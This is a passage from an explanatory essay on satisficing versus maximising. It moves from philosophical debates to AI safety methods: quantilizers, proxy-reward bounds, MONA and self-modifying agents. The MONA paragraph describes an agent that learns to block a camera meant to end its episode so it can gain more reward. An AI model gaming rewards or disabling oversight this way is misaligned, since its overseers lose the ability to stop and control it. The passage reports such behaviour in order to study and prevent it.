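These numbers show only that Greenspan *could* have been optimising, because, as with the −2 in the Allais choices, someone chose them to make the totals come out right. To test whether hassle explains her decision, we can ask whether she would go to Rome if a friend could take her there instantly and without any trouble. If she would, the original description left out something she cares about. If she would still stay, the maximiser needs another explanation and can't just assume that there is one.

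Moe's offers differ only in price. If he takes the fourth offer instead of the highest, he might not care about money beyond that amount. He would then be indifferent between the two highest offers, and his utility function would be flat from the fourth offer upwards. This is also the simplest way to describe Suzy. If all she ultimately wants is at least 9,000,000 units, she is maximising a function that gives 1 to any amount from 9,000,000 upwards and 0 to anything less. Simon's ratings of "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" form a function of the same kind. Here the maximiser is right that we had misdescribed the agent's utility, but the correction makes both options optimal, so the satisficer can still take either one.

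Alternatively, Moe might prefer the fifth offer, all things considered, but still take the fourth. Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, argues that rational satisficing risks making no sense, because we can't say what an agent's good is without saying what its actions properly aim at. His main argument, from the foundations of decision theory, is that utility numbers only record preferences, so there is no separate quantity called utility that Moe could decide he has enough of. Dreier thinks satisficing still makes sense in ethics, where we can say that an act would be better than duty requires.

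Dreier's point is powerful against someone who says "I prefer this, but that has enough utility". But it doesn't show that Moe's choice is impossible, or that we must have misdescribed his preferences. People can act against what they prefer when they are distracted or give in to temptation. The argument from misdescription is therefore too strong, and it would leave the maximiser with no grounds for calling Moe irrational. If Moe does choose less than the best by his own preferences, he seems to have made the mistake that the original claim describes.

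The remaining option is to deny that an agent's reasons all take the form of wanting more of something, as Mark van Roojen does in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*. He holds that some reasons for acting have nothing to do with maximising value, even value from the agent's own point of view. For example, a person who refuses to torture someone isn't trying to minimise the amount of torture they commit over a lifetime. If van Roojen is right, we can't always put the satisficer's reason into a utility function without changing the reason. This helps an agent like Mary, who has such a reason, but not Moe, who by stipulation has none.

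### Ends without a best amount

Tenenbaum defends satisficing without relying on free offers. Suppose a runner wants to complete a marathon and also enjoys singing. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than start training, and one second makes no noticeable difference to her fitness. But if she acts on that preference every time, she will never train or complete the marathon, which she cares about more than any amount of singing.

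Her aims don't specify an exact amount of training, so Tenenbaum thinks she has no maximum to reach. She succeeds if she trains enough and sings enough. At each moment she may act on her preference or train instead, but over the whole period she must train often enough. He argues that this applies even to a perfectly rational agent with unlimited time to calculate, because the lack of a maximum comes from the structure of her aims, not from any weakness of her mind.

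A maximiser can answer that the skipped seconds can't all be harmless. Suppose that skipping 100 hours of training would turn certain success into certain failure. At least one of those 360,000 seconds must then lower her chance of success by 1/360,000 or more. If she values the race at a million times the pleasure of singing for a second, singing instead of training for that second loses her at least 2.8 times the value it gains her. Given a precise enough description of her chances, she would have a best amount of training.

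This answer works if the runner's aim is precise and only her knowledge is limited, but not if "completing a marathon in a reasonable time" has no exact boundary. Tenenbaum argues that nearly all our aims are vague in this way. He also acknowledges that the runner's preferences aren't transitive, so she has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and can't be a counterexample to the claim that an agent who has one should maximise it. His argument instead challenges the assumption that rational people normally have one.

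### When the stated goal is slightly wrong

The case for settling is different when a designer wrote the utility function. If the function is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants, an option may score highest because of an error in the function. An agent that searches harder is more likely to find such an option.

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that searches less hard for the best action. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted chooser, such as a human expert, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility under the stated function and keeps adding actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

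Suppose there are 1,000 plans with stated utilities from 1 to 1,000, and the expert would be equally likely to pick any of them. The stated utilities are correct except for the top plan, which scores 1,000 by exploiting a loophole and is really worth −20,000.

| Agent | Chance of picking the bad plan | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.1% | 479.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 708.5 |
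| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.5% | 795.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 740.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | −1,104.5 |
| Maximiser | 100% | −20,000 |

Taylor proves that, for any cost that is never negative, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This is because a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. With q = 0.1, a plan that had a 0.1% chance can rise to at most 1%. The bound holds even if nobody knows where the errors are. She also shows that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score on the stated utility function.

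The guarantee has limits. If the expert would sometimes do something catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do it ten times as often. The bound also gets much weaker if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps at the same q, a harmful sequence of actions could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the agent has to apply the method to whole plans. The designer must also choose q without knowing how bad the errors are. In the table, q = 0.2 works well but q = 0.01 is disastrous.

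A quantilizer almost always leaves the best path as judged by the stated utility function. Whether that is irrational depends on whose standard we use. A designer who could put probabilities on every possible error could instead build an agent that maximises the expected value of what the designer really wants. Quantilizing is for designers who can't do that. A quantilizer still maximises the stated score, subject to a limit on how far it may depart from the base distribution.

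Later research refines this idea. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), consider a stated reward whose correlation with the true reward is r when a trusted policy is acting. For a single choice, with gains measured in standard deviations, their bound is

true gain ≥ (stated gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the trusted policy. For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the stated rewards follow a bell curve. With q = 0.2, the stated gain is 1.40 and the true gain is at least 0.59. With q = 0.01, the stated gain rises to 2.67, but the bound falls to −1.86, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. Pushing the stated reward higher can therefore use up the guarantee that made it worth pursuing.

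Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead limit how far ahead an agent optimises. In *MONA* (2025), they train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later. In one test, an agent gets rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera is supposed to end the episode after the first box. With ordinary training, the agent learns to block the camera so that it can push in more boxes. An agent trained with their method doesn't learn this, because blocking the camera leads to more reward only in later steps and the overseer has no reason to approve of it. However, the agent also can't discover good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognise.

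Optimising less isn't always safer. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that can rewrite themselves. Suppose such an agent earns at most 1 per step, has a discount factor of 0.9, and always chooses an option within 0.01 of the best. Its future is never worth more than 10. The agent may accept a change to itself that ruins everything from step 67 onwards, because discounting makes that loss worth less than 0.01 at the first step. In the worst case, the loss, as valued at the current step, grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 by step 23, 1 by step 45 and all 10 by step 67.

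An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, never loses more than 0.2 in this model. This result assumes that the stated utility is nearly right everywhere, whereas in the quantilizer example it was exactly right for 999 plans and wrong by 21,000 for the last one. A designer has good reason to want an exact maximiser if they can rule out large errors, and otherwise has good reason to want an agent that stops short of the highest score.
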